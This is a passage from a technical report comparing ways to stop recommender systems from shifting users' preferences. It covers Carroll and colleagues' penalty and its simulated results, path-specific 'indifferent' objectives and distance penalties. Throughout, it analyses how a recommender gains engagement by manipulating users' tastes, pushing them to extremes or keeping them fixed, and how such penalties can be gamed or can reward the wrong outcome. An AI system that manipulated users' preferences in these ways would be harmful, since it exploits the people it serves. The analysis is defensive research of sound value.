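At each step the recommender shows a *slate*, a list of items, and the user picks one. The platform can record slates and picks, but it never observes $u_t$.

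To get from picks to preferences, designers need a *choice model*, which gives the probability that someone with particular preferences will pick each item. Carroll and colleagues use a version of a standard model from economics, the conditional logit:

$$P(x_t = x \mid s_t, u_t) \;\propto\; P(s_t = x)\, e^{\beta_c\, x^\top u_t}$$

Here $P(s_t = x)$ is the share of items on the slate that are of type $x$, and $\beta_c$ measures how consistently people pick what they like best. If $\beta_c$ is zero, they ignore their preferences and pick in proportion to what is on the slate, and if it is large, they nearly always pick a favourite.

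The designers then train a neural network on past slates and picks. The network takes a user's history and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice model turns that distribution into a prediction of the next pick, and training adjusts the network whenever the prediction is poor. The designers give the network no rules for how tastes change, but it has to learn the pattern to predict picks well. Earlier simulations, including the one by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike that Farquhar and colleagues used, relied on hand-written rules.

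The choice model is still an assumption, and Carroll and colleagues consider some assumption of this kind almost unavoidable because the data contain only users' picks. A user who starts picking more political content may have come to like it more, or may just be choosing less carefully, and it may be impossible to tell which from the picks alone.

### Predicting the effect of a new recommender

Once the network is trained, designers can try out a recommender that no real user has met:

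1. Give the network a real user's history and obtain a distribution over the user's next preferences.
2. Let the new recommender choose a slate.
3. Draw a simulated pick, using the probabilities from the choice model.
4. Add the slate and the pick to the history, and repeat for as many steps as needed.
5. Run the whole sequence many times and average the predicted preferences.

This procedure predicts the future tastes of people whom an earlier recommender may already have changed. If that recommender pushed its users to an extreme, a forecast that starts from their present tastes would miss the damage. A penalty therefore also requires an estimate of how the same users would have developed under a different recommender from the beginning.

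Carroll and colleagues use two networks for this task. The first estimates a user's initial preferences from their later choices. The second starts from that estimate and predicts how the preferences would have developed under the alternative recommender. Because the records don't show what users would have done under a different recommender, they train the second network to reconstruct what users did from their estimated initial preferences.

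### The price of a shift

Carroll and colleagues name a few safe shifts and treat large departures from them as suspect, rather than trying to list harmful shifts. In the first, the user keeps their initial preferences, $u_0$. Carroll and colleagues call this choice very crude, since people also change for their own reasons. The second is the preferences the user would have formed under a random recommender, $u_t^{\mathrm{rnd}}$, which they call *natural preference shifts*. Ideally, they would use the preferences of someone who could see all existing content and fully control how their own tastes developed. The random recommender is a practical but debatable substitute.

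They measure the distance between the preferences a recommender $\pi$ produces and the safe ones as

$$D(u^{\pi}_{0:T},\, u^{\mathrm{safe}}_{0:T}) \;=\; \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[(x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\pi} - (x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\mathrm{safe}}\big]$$

The first term is the user's engagement with the items they picked. The second is the engagement someone with the safe preferences would have had with the same items. The distance is large when a recommender serves people things they now enjoy but would not have enjoyed without its influence.

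In the simulation, tastes and items are directions on a circle, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they match, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they are opposite. Suppose a user's tastes start at 130°, the recommender moves them to 270°, and the user picks an item at 270°. Engagement is 1, but with the user's original tastes it would have been cos 140°, or about −0.77, so this step adds 1.77 to the distance.

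Unlike an ordinary distance, the formula can give zero or a negative number when the user's taste has changed. If the taste moves from 130° to 190° and the user picks an item at 160°, the old taste and the new one rate the item equally, so the step adds nothing to the penalty. If the taste moves from 130° to 180° and the user picks an item at 130°, the step adds about −0.36. A recommender can therefore lower its penalty by showing items that suit people's old tastes better than their present ones. Carroll and colleagues say that other measures could easily replace theirs.

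The penalized objective subtracts both distances from engagement, each multiplied by a weight:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\hat r_t(u_t^{\pi})\big] \;-\; \nu_1\, D(u^{\pi}_{0:T}, u_0) \;-\; \nu_2\, D(u^{\pi}_{0:T}, u^{\mathrm{rnd}}_{0:T})$$

Both distances contain the user's actual engagement, so the terms can be collected and rescaled. With $a$ and $b$ as the new weights, the objective used in training comes to

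$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\Big[(x_t^{\pi})^\top\big(u_t^{\pi} + a\,u_0 + b\,u_t^{\mathrm{rnd}}\big)\Big]$$

In this form, the recommender earns points for items that suit the user's actual tastes, their initial tastes and their natural tastes, which brings the penalty closer to indifference than its name suggests. (The paper's pseudocode adds the distance to the reward where the text subtracts it. This looks like a misprint, and anyone who followed it would reward the shift.)

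Carroll and colleagues describe the three terms as a hedge. None of the terms captures what is good for a user, but the team hopes that a recommender that does reasonably well on all three will avoid the worst outcomes. They accept that the method will also penalize some harmless recommenders, because no list of safe shifts will be complete.

### The simulated test

The simulated users start with tastes clustered around 130°. Carroll and colleagues programmed them to pick more consistently when their tastes lie near 80°, and most consistently near 270°. Users who pick more consistently choose items they like more, which produces more engagement. A recommender can therefore gain by moving users to 270°. Under random recommendations, users drift mostly towards 80°.

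The rule for how users' tastes change comes from an economic theory of chosen preferences by Bernheim and colleagues. At each step, users tend to adopt tastes that they expect their future feed to satisfy, though they also care about engagement under their current tastes. They expect the future feed to resemble whatever is most common in the present one, so a recommender can shift their tastes by filling the feed with one kind of item.

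The records were 10,000 sequences of slates and picks, each ten steps long. Carroll and colleagues trained a small transformer, the kind of network that underlies chatbots, on 7,500 of them and kept the rest to check its predictions. They then trained recommenders with and without the penalty, giving the three terms equal weight.

They first gave the recommenders perfect knowledge of how the users behave, so that the network's errors would not affect the assessment of the penalty. The table shows average totals over 1,000 sequences.

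| Score | Short-sighted, no penalty | Long-run, no penalty | Short-sighted, penalty | Long-run, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement under actual tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Engagement under initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Engagement under natural tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, long-run training produced the most engagement and the lowest sum. Users chose things that, with their original tastes, they would on average have been indifferent to or mildly disliked. The penalty raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05 and kept users' tastes visibly closer to what they were at the start and to what they would naturally have become.

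The penalty reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or by about 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would agree. Engagement was only about 8 percent lower than with the short-sighted recommender, which is closer to what platforms traditionally used. Some of the lost engagement had also come from making users more predictable, so the penalty was meant to remove it. A platform could keep more of the engagement by choosing smaller weights, but the paper tests only equal weights.

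The sum calls for caution as a measure of success because the penalized recommenders trained on it. Their high scores show that the training worked but are little evidence of whether users were better off. The long-run recommender with the penalty also scored higher under users' initial tastes (6.21) than under the tastes they actually had (5.28). Its distance from initial preferences was therefore −0.93, so the penalty term was rewarding it for serving users' old tastes.

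The short-sighted recommender did better on every measure, including engagement, with the penalty than without it. It cannot have planned this, since it looks only one step ahead, and Carroll and colleagues describe its behaviour as somewhat arbitrary.

### Results with a learned user model

A real platform would not know its users perfectly. It would have to train the recommender on the network's simulated users and use the same network to measure the shift. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the learned model and compared its estimates with the truth.

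| Long-run recommender | True engagement | True sum | Sum as the learned model estimates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge, no penalty | 7.49 | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Perfect knowledge, penalty | 5.28 | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Learned model, no penalty | 6.40 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Learned model, penalty | 5.48 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

Training on the learned model worked almost as well as training with perfect knowledge. The penalized recommender reached a true sum of 15.52, compared with 16.05 with perfect knowledge. Its engagement was about 14 percent lower than that of the unpenalized recommender trained the same way.

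The learned model was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. It estimated a sum of 7.17 for the unpenalized recommender trained on it, more than twice the true value of 3.36. Most of the error came from the score for natural tastes, which it estimated at 1.48 when the true value was −1.83. The errors made both unpenalized recommenders look safer than they were. The model still ranked each penalized recommender well above its unpenalized counterpart, the comparison a designer would care about most. It put the two penalized recommenders in the wrong order, but their true sums were close.

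The conditions also favoured the network. Half of its training records came from a recommender that showed the full mixture of content 80 percent of the time, so its training data included behaviour close to that of the random recommender it later had to imitate. Carroll and colleagues did this deliberately, assuming that real platforms have records from many different recommenders. They found that the network did somewhat worse at predicting how particular users would have developed under a recommender they had not encountered, which is the estimate the penalty relies on.

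They also tested the effect of a wrong choice model by giving the network false values for how consistently people choose at each point on the circle. With a moderate error, the network predicted preferences nearly as well as a method that knew exactly how users change. Larger errors made its preference predictions worse. The network also became worse at predicting picks as the choice model became less accurate. A platform can observe picks, so it could use them to compare choice models.

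That check is limited because different preferences can lead to the same picks, so a model may predict behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about what people want. The false model in the test also had the right mathematical form and was wrong only in its numbers, whereas real people may not fit that form. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who deliberately lower their click rate to limit how far a platform moves their opinions. A choice model that treated every missed click as a lack of interest would be wrong about what these users want.

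Carroll and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users, because they needed to know the users' true preferences to check the estimates. They chose an environment in which a recommender would benefit from manipulation, and acknowledge that not every real setting is like this. The simulated users had to pick something from every slate and could not leave. Real users also change their minds because of what they believe about the world, and modelling this might take far more data. Carroll and colleagues also use "preferences" to mean whatever explains a person's choice at a given moment, which may not match what the person wants in the long term.

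### Later penalties and limits

In the 2024 paper, the same lead author was more cautious about the approach. Carroll and colleagues point out that scoring by natural preferences can still reward influence. They adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man, Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but he would come to hate the life of a poet. Judged by the preferences he would have had without the assistant, each year he spends as a poet is a success, so the assistant gains by pushing him into a life that makes him miserable. The 2022 objective would also count his actual misery, but whether that would stop the assistant depends on the weights.

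A penalty can also apply to the harmful content people consume. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) looks for recommendations that balance click rates against this harm, accounting for the way recommendations change people's interests. This requires judging which content is harmful, but not which preferences are acceptable. In a film-recommendation test that combined real data with simulation, the paper's policies did better than the alternatives at raising clicks and reducing harm together.

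The size of the penalty matters more than the 2022 experiment suggests. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, study a mathematical model in which users' opinions respond to their neighbours, their own inner beliefs and a recommender. The recommender gains engagement when its recommendations agree with a user's opinion. It is penalised when users' opinions are extreme, when it moves opinions away from where they would have settled without it, and when it recommends too strongly.

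A simplified version with one user and one topic shows why the weights matter. Let $x$ be the user's opinion, $u$ the position the recommender promotes, and zero both the neutral opinion and the one the user would have held anyway. The cost at each moment is

$$-w_E\,xu + (w_P + w_D)\,x^2 + w_X\,u^2$$

where $w_E$ is the weight on engagement, $w_P$ on extreme opinions, $w_D$ on departures from the baseline and $w_X$ on strong recommendations. For any opinion $x$, the cheapest recommendation is $u = w_E x / 2w_X$. Putting this back into the formula leaves a cost of

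$$\Big(w_P + w_D - \frac{w_E^2}{4w_X}\Big)x^2$$

If the expression in brackets is positive, the recommender does worse as the user's opinions become more extreme, and if it is negative, the recommender does better. Mariano and Frasca prove a version of this condition for many users and topics. When the weights satisfy it, opinions settle at a single stable point. When engagement is weighted too heavily, opinions can grow without limit, or there may be no best recommendation.

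The total penalty required grows with the square of the engagement weight. With $w_X = 1$ and $w_E = 2$, the two penalties must add up to more than 1, and if the platform doubles the weight on engagement, they must add up to more than 4. A penalty that worked when a product launched could therefore fail if the company later gave engagement more weight. The result is purely theoretical and relies on simple equations for how opinions move, and real opinions probably don't grow without limit. Still, it gives designers a way to work out in advance whether a penalty is large enough, which the 2022 paper does not.

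Two papers from 2026 continue work on this model. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* finds that when the condition fails, the best policy under the platform's own objective may no longer keep opinions stable. *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* considers only weights that satisfy the condition and compares a centralised recommender with two more restricted designs.

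*Constructive Alignment* replaces the price with a limit. It compares the expected preferences $\theta_t$ under the system's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$, and accepts a policy only if the gap stays within two bounds:

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_t \Delta(t) \le B, \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max}$$

The first bound, $B$, limits total influence, and the second, $\delta_{\max}$, limits the gap at any one step. A system that faces only a penalty will shift preferences whenever the extra engagement outweighs the penalty, whereas a limit holds no matter how much engagement the system would gain by exceeding it. A stricter rule against causing any shift at all would leave many systems with nothing useful to do.

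The paper presents the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but $\Delta(t)$ measures the whole gap that has opened up by step $t$, so a slow drift would eventually reach the cap just as a sudden jump would. The gap is also a difference between averages, so a policy equally likely to push a person to either of two opposite extremes could leave the average unchanged and use none of the budget. The paper leaves the distance measure, the baseline and both bounds for others to choose, and it includes no experiment.

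### Evidence from real users

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a preference-shift penalty on real users, though researchers have made progress on some of the parts such a test would need.

Simulated users have become more detailed. In *SimUSER*, Bougie and Watanabe (2025) use language models to play users, with personas drawn from historical data and a memory of what they have seen. They report a closer match to real people than earlier simulators achieved, and when they used the simulation to adjust a recommender's settings, engagement rose among real users. This is good evidence that a simulator can predict engagement, but a penalty requires predicting how tastes would change under an unfamiliar recommender, which is harder to check. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey of the field, includes both matching real data and reproducing people's causal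 responses among its standards for judging a simulator.

Measuring a shift in preferences on a commercial platform is possible but difficult. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse* (2023) investigates whether Amazon's book recommender made it harder over time for customers to change their preferences, using a measure called Barrier-to-Exit. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) explains why outsiders rarely get further. Most large platforms keep their recommenders secret, and even with full access, researchers would have to argue about values before calling a shift harmful. The paper also suggests that a company could ask people questions, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and use the answers in its recommender. Designers could use such answers to check a learned user model against something other than clicks, though an answer given after months of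 use may already reflect the recommender's influence.

A large randomised experiment on a real platform gives another reason to test penalties outside simulation. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) studied a temporary campaign meant to promote social good. The recommender learned from how people behaved during the campaign and changed what it showed them, and people remained more engaged after the campaign ended. A preference penalty, which the experiment did not test, would also change what people see and click on. If the recommender, or the user model behind the penalty, kept learning from those clicks, the penalty's effects could drift from what designers predicted before release.

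## The two objectives compared on one set of choices

The penalty that Carroll and colleagues used in 2022 amounts to a blend of the ordinary objective and something close to indifference, so the two remedies are more alike than they sound. The algebra and invented examples below are original to this report.

### One formula for both

Take any plan that a recommender could follow. Let $A$ be the total value of the items the user picks, according to the preferences the user will have under that plan. Let $B$ be the total value of the same items according to the user's baseline preferences. The ordinary objective is $A$. The 2022 penalty subtracts some multiple $k$ of the gap between the two:

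$$A - k(A - B) \;=\; (1-k)A + kB$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average. At $k = 0$ it is the ordinary objective. At $k = 1$ only baseline preferences count, not how much the user comes to like the result. For values in between, both count.

The weight $k$ sets how many points of $A$ make up for each lost point of $B$. Suppose that shifting someone's preferences raises $A$ by $a$ points and lowers $B$ by $b$ points. The system gains from the shift if $(1-k)a$ is greater than $kb$. Making up for one lost point of $B$ takes one point of $A$ at $k = 1/2$, two at $k = 2/3$, and nine at $k = 0.9$.

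A heavier penalty therefore reduces the system's gain from manipulation, but no weight below 1 removes that gain in every case. If a shift raises $A$ and leaves $B$ unchanged, the system gains from it however close $k$ is to 1. A recommender could do this by turning a mild liking for gardening into a passion while still showing the same gardening articles. The graphical test from Everitt and colleagues gives the same result at $k = 0.01$ and $k = 0.99$, because the path from preferences to the score exists in both cases. The formula also shows that the gain from such a shift shrinks in proportion to $1-k$.

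When $k$ is above 1, the weight on $A$ is negative, so the system scores higher when the user enjoys things less. Suppose a user has lost interest in gardening and the recommender keeps serving it, for an $A$ of 1 and a $B$ of 5. At $k = 2$ this plan scores 9, beating a plan with an $A$ and a $B$ of 6, which scores 6. A designer who thought of the penalty as an ordinary fine might raise $k$ well above 1 to be safe, and would then reward the recommender for serving people things they no longer like.

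### The weight in the 2022 experiment

Carroll and colleagues used two baselines, so with $B_0$ for value by initial preferences and $B_n$ for value by natural ones, their objective is

$$A - \nu_1(A - B_0) - \nu_2(A - B_n) \;=\; (1-\nu_1-\nu_2)A + \nu_1 B_0 + \nu_2 B_n$$

The experiment weighted the three terms equally, which requires $\nu_1 = \nu_2 = 1/3$ and makes the total penalty weight $k = 2/3$. Its objective was therefore two-thirds of the way from the ordinary objective to scoring by baseline preferences alone.

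For the long-run recommender trained with the penalty, the "distance" from initial preferences was negative ($5.28 - 6.21 = -0.93$), and the distance from natural preferences was $5.28 - 4.57 = 0.71$. A third of each is $-0.31$ and $0.24$, which sum to $-0.07$, so subtracting the penalty added 0.07 to the recommender's score. For the long-run recommender trained without a penalty, the same formula would have subtracted 5.38 from an engagement of 7.49.

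The published results also show how much the choice of $2/3$ matters. In the table below, $B$ is the average of the two baseline scores, and the last column gives the weights at which each recommender would rank first among the four.

| Recommender | $A$ | $B$ | Ranks first when $k$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.59 | below 0.25 |
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 2.00 | never |
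| Short-sighted, penalty | 6.20 | 3.36 | between 0.25 and 0.31 |
| Long-run, penalty | 5.28 | 5.39 | above 0.31 |

Anyone who gives baseline preferences at least a third of the weight would choose the long-run recommender with the penalty, so the result doesn't depend on the exact weight tested. But this doesn't show how a recommender trained at another weight would behave, because all four were trained at either 0 or $2/3$. A recommender trained at $k = 0.4$ might have kept more engagement and still had little effect on users' tastes.

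### Why a weight of 1 falls short of indifference

At $k = 1$ the score depends only on $B$, so it values the outcome by baseline preferences, as the path-specific objective does. The two objectives differ because $B$ is the baseline value of the items the user actually picks, and the user picks with their actual preferences, including any the system has changed. The system's actions can therefore still affect the score by changing the user's preferences, and so their choices.

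Suppose a recommender has to fill half of every slate with gardening articles and half with politics. According to baseline preferences, a gardening article is worth 2 and a politics article 1. The user picks one article according to the 2022 choice model, with consistency $\beta_c = 1$.

| User's real values (gardening, politics) | Chance of picking gardening | Score at $k = 1$ | Path-specific score |
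|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (2, 1) | 73% | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| New interest in politics (1, 2) | 27% | 1.27 | 1.73 |
| Stronger taste for gardening (4, 1) | 95% | 1.95 | 1.73 |

At $k = 1$ the recommender loses 0.46 points per pick if the user becomes interested in politics, whatever the cause, and gains 0.22 if it makes the user keener on gardening. It therefore has a reason to preserve the user's existing taste for gardening and even to strengthen it. Carroll and colleagues warned that blindly optimising for initial preferences could produce a system that "actively tries to keep the user preferences static".

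The path-specific score is the same in every row because the calculation uses baseline preferences both to simulate the pick and to value it. In the recommender simulation that Farquhar and colleagues used, a user's preference for a topic is the probability of a click, so inserting the default preferences also changes the simulated clicks. The frozen preference model that Everitt and colleagues proposed has a similar effect in their example, because real clicks don't count.

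In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues list both of the 2022 methods under a single objective, "natural shifts reward", which scores each step by the preferences the person would have had at that step if the system had done nothing. They claim only that the methods are similar to this objective, which is fair as a description of whose preferences are used for scoring. But the methods differ in two ways that the shared label doesn't show. Unlike a path-specific objective, the 2022 penalty kept a third of its weight on actual preferences and let those preferences determine what users picked.

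### Charging for distance instead

A designer could also charge directly for how far preferences have moved, without asking what the movement did to the value of anything:

$$A - w\,d(z, \bar z)$$

Here $z$ is the person's real preferences, $\bar z$ is the baseline, $d$ is a measure of the distance between them, and $w$ is the penalty per unit of distance. Farquhar and colleagues used cosine distance to measure drift in their simulation, but only to report results, not to train a recommender. Mariano and Frasca's model of opinions does include such a penalty, on squared departures from a baseline opinion.

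A large change in taste can produce a distance penalty but no value-gap penalty. When a taste turns from 130° to 190° in the 2022 simulation and the user picks an item halfway between, the value gap is zero, but the cosine distance is $1 - \cos 60°$, or 0.5. A small change can't produce a large value gap when tastes and items are both vectors of length 1, as they are on the circle, because the gap at any step is at most the straight-line distance between the old and new tastes. A distance penalty therefore covers side effects that a value-gap penalty would miss.

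The drawback of a distance penalty is that it adds an arrow from preferences directly to utility in the causal influence diagram. Suppose a designer has already built a path-specific objective, so that no path leads from the system's action through preferences to its utility, and then adds a distance penalty as an extra precaution. The penalty restores such a path, so the diagram again admits an instrumental control incentive on preferences. The system can now gain by keeping preferences close to the baseline.

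The penalty gives the system a reason to resist changes it had no part in. Suppose the baseline is the user's initial preferences, and a friend gets the user interested in politics, moving their tastes by 0.5. At a penalty weight of 10, the system loses 5 points. It would give up nearly 5 points of service quality to prevent the change, perhaps by burying political articles or showing only the dullest ones. Per unit of distance, the system gains as much from preventing the friend's influence as from refraining from exerting its own.

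A better baseline reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If $\bar z$ is a forecast of how the user would have developed without the system, and the forecast includes the friend, then the new interest incurs no penalty. The system now has an incentive to make the user's preferences match the forecast, rather than to keep them fixed. No forecast covers every conversation, book or change of job, so the system gains by reversing any changes in preference that the forecast missed. It also gains by producing changes that were forecast but didn't happen. If the forecast is that an election will make the user keener on politics, and the user stays bored, the system gains by pushing the user towards politics.

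A system can also keep people's preferences fixed when it has no incentive to do so. Carroll and colleagues give a version of the Bob example in which he already believes conspiracy theories when the system records his preferences. If he later returns to his natural state by chance, the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories, because the recorded preferences favour them, and he becomes a believer again. His current beliefs aren't part of the score, so in the narrow sense his relapse is a side effect. Recording his preferences again from time to time may not help, since after the relapse he would ask for more conspiracy theories. A distance penalty with the same baseline would make things worse, because the relapse itself would then raise the system's score.

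### Five options

Suppose a recommender has five options for a user who likes gardening and is mildly interested in several other topics.

- **Hook:** show a run of outraged politics articles that leave the user craving more.
- **Inform:** show careful articles about a local planning dispute, which the user comes to care about after learning what is at stake.
- **Serve narrowly:** show only gardening articles, which the user enjoys, though other interests fade for lack of exposure.
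- **Serve broadly:** show gardening articles mixed with the user's other interests.
- **Show nothing:** leave the user to do something else.

The table gives each option's value under the preferences it would induce ($A$), its value under baseline preferences ($B$), and how far it would move the user's preferences. The last two columns give each option's score under each penalty at one sample weight. For simplicity, assume the user would pick the same items with either set of preferences, so that $B$ is also the path-specific score.

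| Option | $A$ | $B$ | Shift | Value-gap penalty, $k = 2/3$ | Distance penalty, $w = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hook | 10 | 2 | 0.8 | 4.67 | 2 |
| Inform | 9 | 5 | 0.5 | 6.33 | 4 |
| Serve narrowly | 6.2 | 6.2 | 0.6 | 6.2 | 0.2 |
| Serve broadly | 6 | 6 | 0.1 | 6 | 5 |
| Show nothing | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

An ordinary recommender hooks the user, which earns it 10 points. An indifferent one serves narrowly, because that option has the highest value of $B$, 6.2. A penalized recommender's choice depends on the weight on the penalty.

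| Objective | Weight | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Value-gap penalty | below 0.25 | Hook |
| | 0.25 to 0.7 | Inform |
| | above 0.7 | Serve narrowly |
| Distance penalty | below 3.33 | Hook |
| | 3.33 to 7.5 | Inform |
| | 7.5 to 30 | Serve broadly |
| | above 30 | Show nothing |

Each switch happens where the saving on the penalty equals the loss in $A$. Moving from hook to inform lowers $A$ by 1 point and narrows the value gap by 4, so it is worthwhile once $k$ passes $1/4$. Moving on to serving narrowly lowers $A$ by another 2.8 points and closes the remaining gap of 4, so it is worthwhile once $k$ passes 0.7. Under the distance penalty, moving from hook to inform lowers $A$ by the same 1 point and reduces the shift by 0.3 units, so the penalty per unit has to reach 3.33. Serving broadly instead of informing lowers $A$ by 3 points and reduces the shift by 0.4 units, so the penalty per unit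 has to reach 7.5. Showing nothing lowers $A$ by a further 3 points and removes the last 0.1 units of shift, which is worthwhile only if the penalty per unit is above 30.

The weights on the two penalties aren't comparable. The value-gap weight $k$ has no units and a natural maximum of 1. The distance weight $w$ is measured in points per unit of shift, so if the platform started counting each click as two points, every threshold for $w$ would double. A designer also can't tell from the formula how large to make $w$.

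### What the choices leave out

The indifferent recommender serves narrowly because that option scores 0.2 points more than serving broadly, even though it moves the user's tastes six times as far. Its objective neither rewards nor penalizes that movement. If an error in the forecast of $B$ favored serving broadly by slightly more than 0.2, the recommender would serve broadly, and the user's tastes would barely move, but only by luck. It also doesn't recommend the articles on the planning dispute, because the user, who hasn't yet read about the dispute, values them at only 5.

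A value-gap penalty also misses the shift of 0.6 from serving narrowly, because that option has a gap of zero. No weight from 0 to 1 leads the recommender to serve broadly, which scores 0.2 worse than serving narrowly on both $A$ and $B$. With weights in the middle range, the recommender informs the user, as many people would want. At the 2022 weight of $2/3$, that option wins by 0.13. But the recommender picks it based on $A$ and $B$, which don't show whether the user learned anything. A milder hook with an $A$ of 9 and a $B$ of 5 would score the same.

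The distance penalty is the only one of the three that leads to serving broadly, and it never leads to serving narrowly, because informing the user brings more engagement with less shift. But it ignores $B$, so two options that move the user equally far get the same penalty even if the user would originally have welcomed one and hated the other. A heavy penalty also rules out useful service along with manipulation. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues examined the extreme case, an objective that maximises real-time reward provided the person's preferences evolve exactly as they would have without the system. In most of their examples, it allowed only doing nothing. In the example here, too, showing nothing is the only option with no shift.

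A designer could combine the remedies by scoring with $B$ and subtracting a small penalty for distance, $B - w\,d$. Serving broadly then overtakes serving narrowly at $w = 0.4$, compared with $w = 7.5$ under the distance penalty alone, and stays ahead until $w$ reaches 30. The penalty can be so much smaller because the indifferent score has already removed the extra points for hooking or informing the user, leaving a difference of only 0.2 to outweigh.

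The combination still brings back the arrow from preferences to utility, and with it the incentive to keep preferences fixed, but a lower penalty weakens that incentive. If the friend's influence would move the user's tastes by 0.5, a system with a penalty of 7.5 per unit of change would give up as much as 3.75 points of service to stop it, which is more than the difference between serving broadly and showing nothing. With a penalty of 0.4, it would give up at most 0.2 points.

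## How much influence remains once the reason for it is gone

In the gardening example, the indifferent recommender narrowed the user's interests without gaining anything by it. How much designers should worry about such cases depends on how much harmful influence is a side effect like this one. Indifference removes most of the harm if systems cause it mainly by changing preferences in ways that raise their score. But it leaves side effects in place, and somebody has to measure the shift in preferences to discourage them.

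### Stability

Indifference makes a system safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning hard to harm by accident. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box. It opens easily when pressed in the right places, but stays shut when someone who doesn't know the trick fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet.

Farquhar and colleagues also borrow a distinction from computing. Requiring people to type out a full command before deleting their files protects against accidents but not against an attacker, while a password protects against both. Path-specific objectives suit things that are hard to damage by accident but easy to damage on purpose. They consider people's preferences a standard example.

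Whether preferences are hard to damage by accident is an empirical question. The paper suggests that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and are influenced in many directions. That is a reasonable guess about politics in general, where rival influences partly cancel out. It is less reassuring about a personalised feed, because one recommender chooses everything a person sees on its platform and may push them the same way every day.

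A designer can prove that a state is unstable by finding one ordinary behaviour that harms it. To prove that it is stable, the designer would have to rule out harm from everything a system might do while pursuing other goals. No delicate state could pass that test for all conceivable behaviour, because if a state is manipulable, some course of action damages it, and a system could take that course for unrelated reasons. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that stability is contingent, empirical and a matter of degree.

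A finding that people's preferences are stable can also go out of date. If a platform adds new content, improves its predictions or persuades people to spend twice as long on it, it changes the behaviour that their preferences have to withstand. Assuming stability is safer for things that designers can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward. Frozen preference models and the other methods that the 2022 paper generalises also depend on this assumption, though their inventors had not acknowledged it.

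### Drift in the recommender simulation

The world in the paper's own recommender experiment was unstable because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw. Each run had a population of small neural networks acting as recommenders. At each of 2,000 steps, a recommender made ten recommendations and adjusted itself to predict clicks better. Every ten steps, the simulation replaced the worst recommenders with copies of the best.

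Learning to predict the next click doesn't reward a recommender for the tastes its users will have later. But the contest between recommenders can reward it for those tastes, because a recommender scores higher when its users have become more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues therefore used the default tastes to calculate the score that decided the contest. They repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds.

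All three ways of filling in the default tastes slowed the drift by similar amounts, though the policy baseline did slightly better. None meaningfully reduced the accuracy of the recommendations. The designers had not marked users' loyalty to the platform as delicate, so it changed about as fast as before, as they intended.

But users' tastes kept drifting, as they did to some extent even under random recommendations. Accuracy explains much of the difference between a random recommender and an indifferent one. Over a full run, a recommender makes 20,000 recommendations, or about 2,000 for each type of user if all types turn up equally often. A random recommender spreads these over ten topics, at about 200 each. A perfectly accurate one could use all 2,000 on the user's favourite topic, and each would strengthen that taste. Accurate recommendations therefore make users more predictable even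 when that isn't the recommender's goal.

The same effect is sharper with the method that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike proposed, which moves recommenders between groups of users to weaken the incentive to shape tastes. At first the method slowed learning, and tastes drifted less. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, which made tastes drift more.

The experiment supports both sides of the disagreement. The incentive caused some of the drift, since removing it slowed the drift with little downside. Side effects caused the rest, which indifference could not prevent. We can infer little about real platforms from the proportions, because exposure always increases fondness in the simulation, so users never tire of a topic. The experiment also measured only how far tastes moved. Farquhar and colleagues say they could not score the outcomes for harm because they don't know what desirable behaviour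 towards users' preferences would be.

### Influence that no reward asks for

Armstrong and Gorman had already argued in *Counterfactual control incentives* that a system can still influence something systematically after designers have removed its incentive to do so. They were criticizing an early version of the frozen preference model, which Carey and colleagues had proposed for recommender systems.

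The test case is a mobile game that makes money when players buy equipment. The software chooses each newcomer's first opponent. If it picks a stronger player with an expensive weapon, the newcomer loses, decides the weapon was the reason, and buys one. The proposed remedy is to predict purchases from the newcomer's original ranking of the weapons, so that the software gains nothing by changing that ranking.

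Suppose first that the software can match the newcomer with an opponent who has a plain longsword or one who has a flashy, expensive sword that is no better. The newcomer learns from either match that swords are useful. Under the original ranking, the newcomer would buy the cheaper sword in both cases, so the software gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy sword, and the remedy works.

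If the flashy sword is replaced with an equally flashy mace, a newcomer who watches it being used also starts to learn how to fight with it, because people use maces differently from swords. The match then changes both the newcomer's ranking of the weapons and their knowledge of the game. To apply the remedy, the software has to predict what someone would buy if they had picked up mace skills but kept their original ranking. It never observes such a player, and two different rules fit all the players it does observe.

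| Rule the software has learned | After a longsword opponent | After a mace opponent | After a mace opponent, with the original ranking restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players buy what they rank highest | Longsword | Mace | Longsword |
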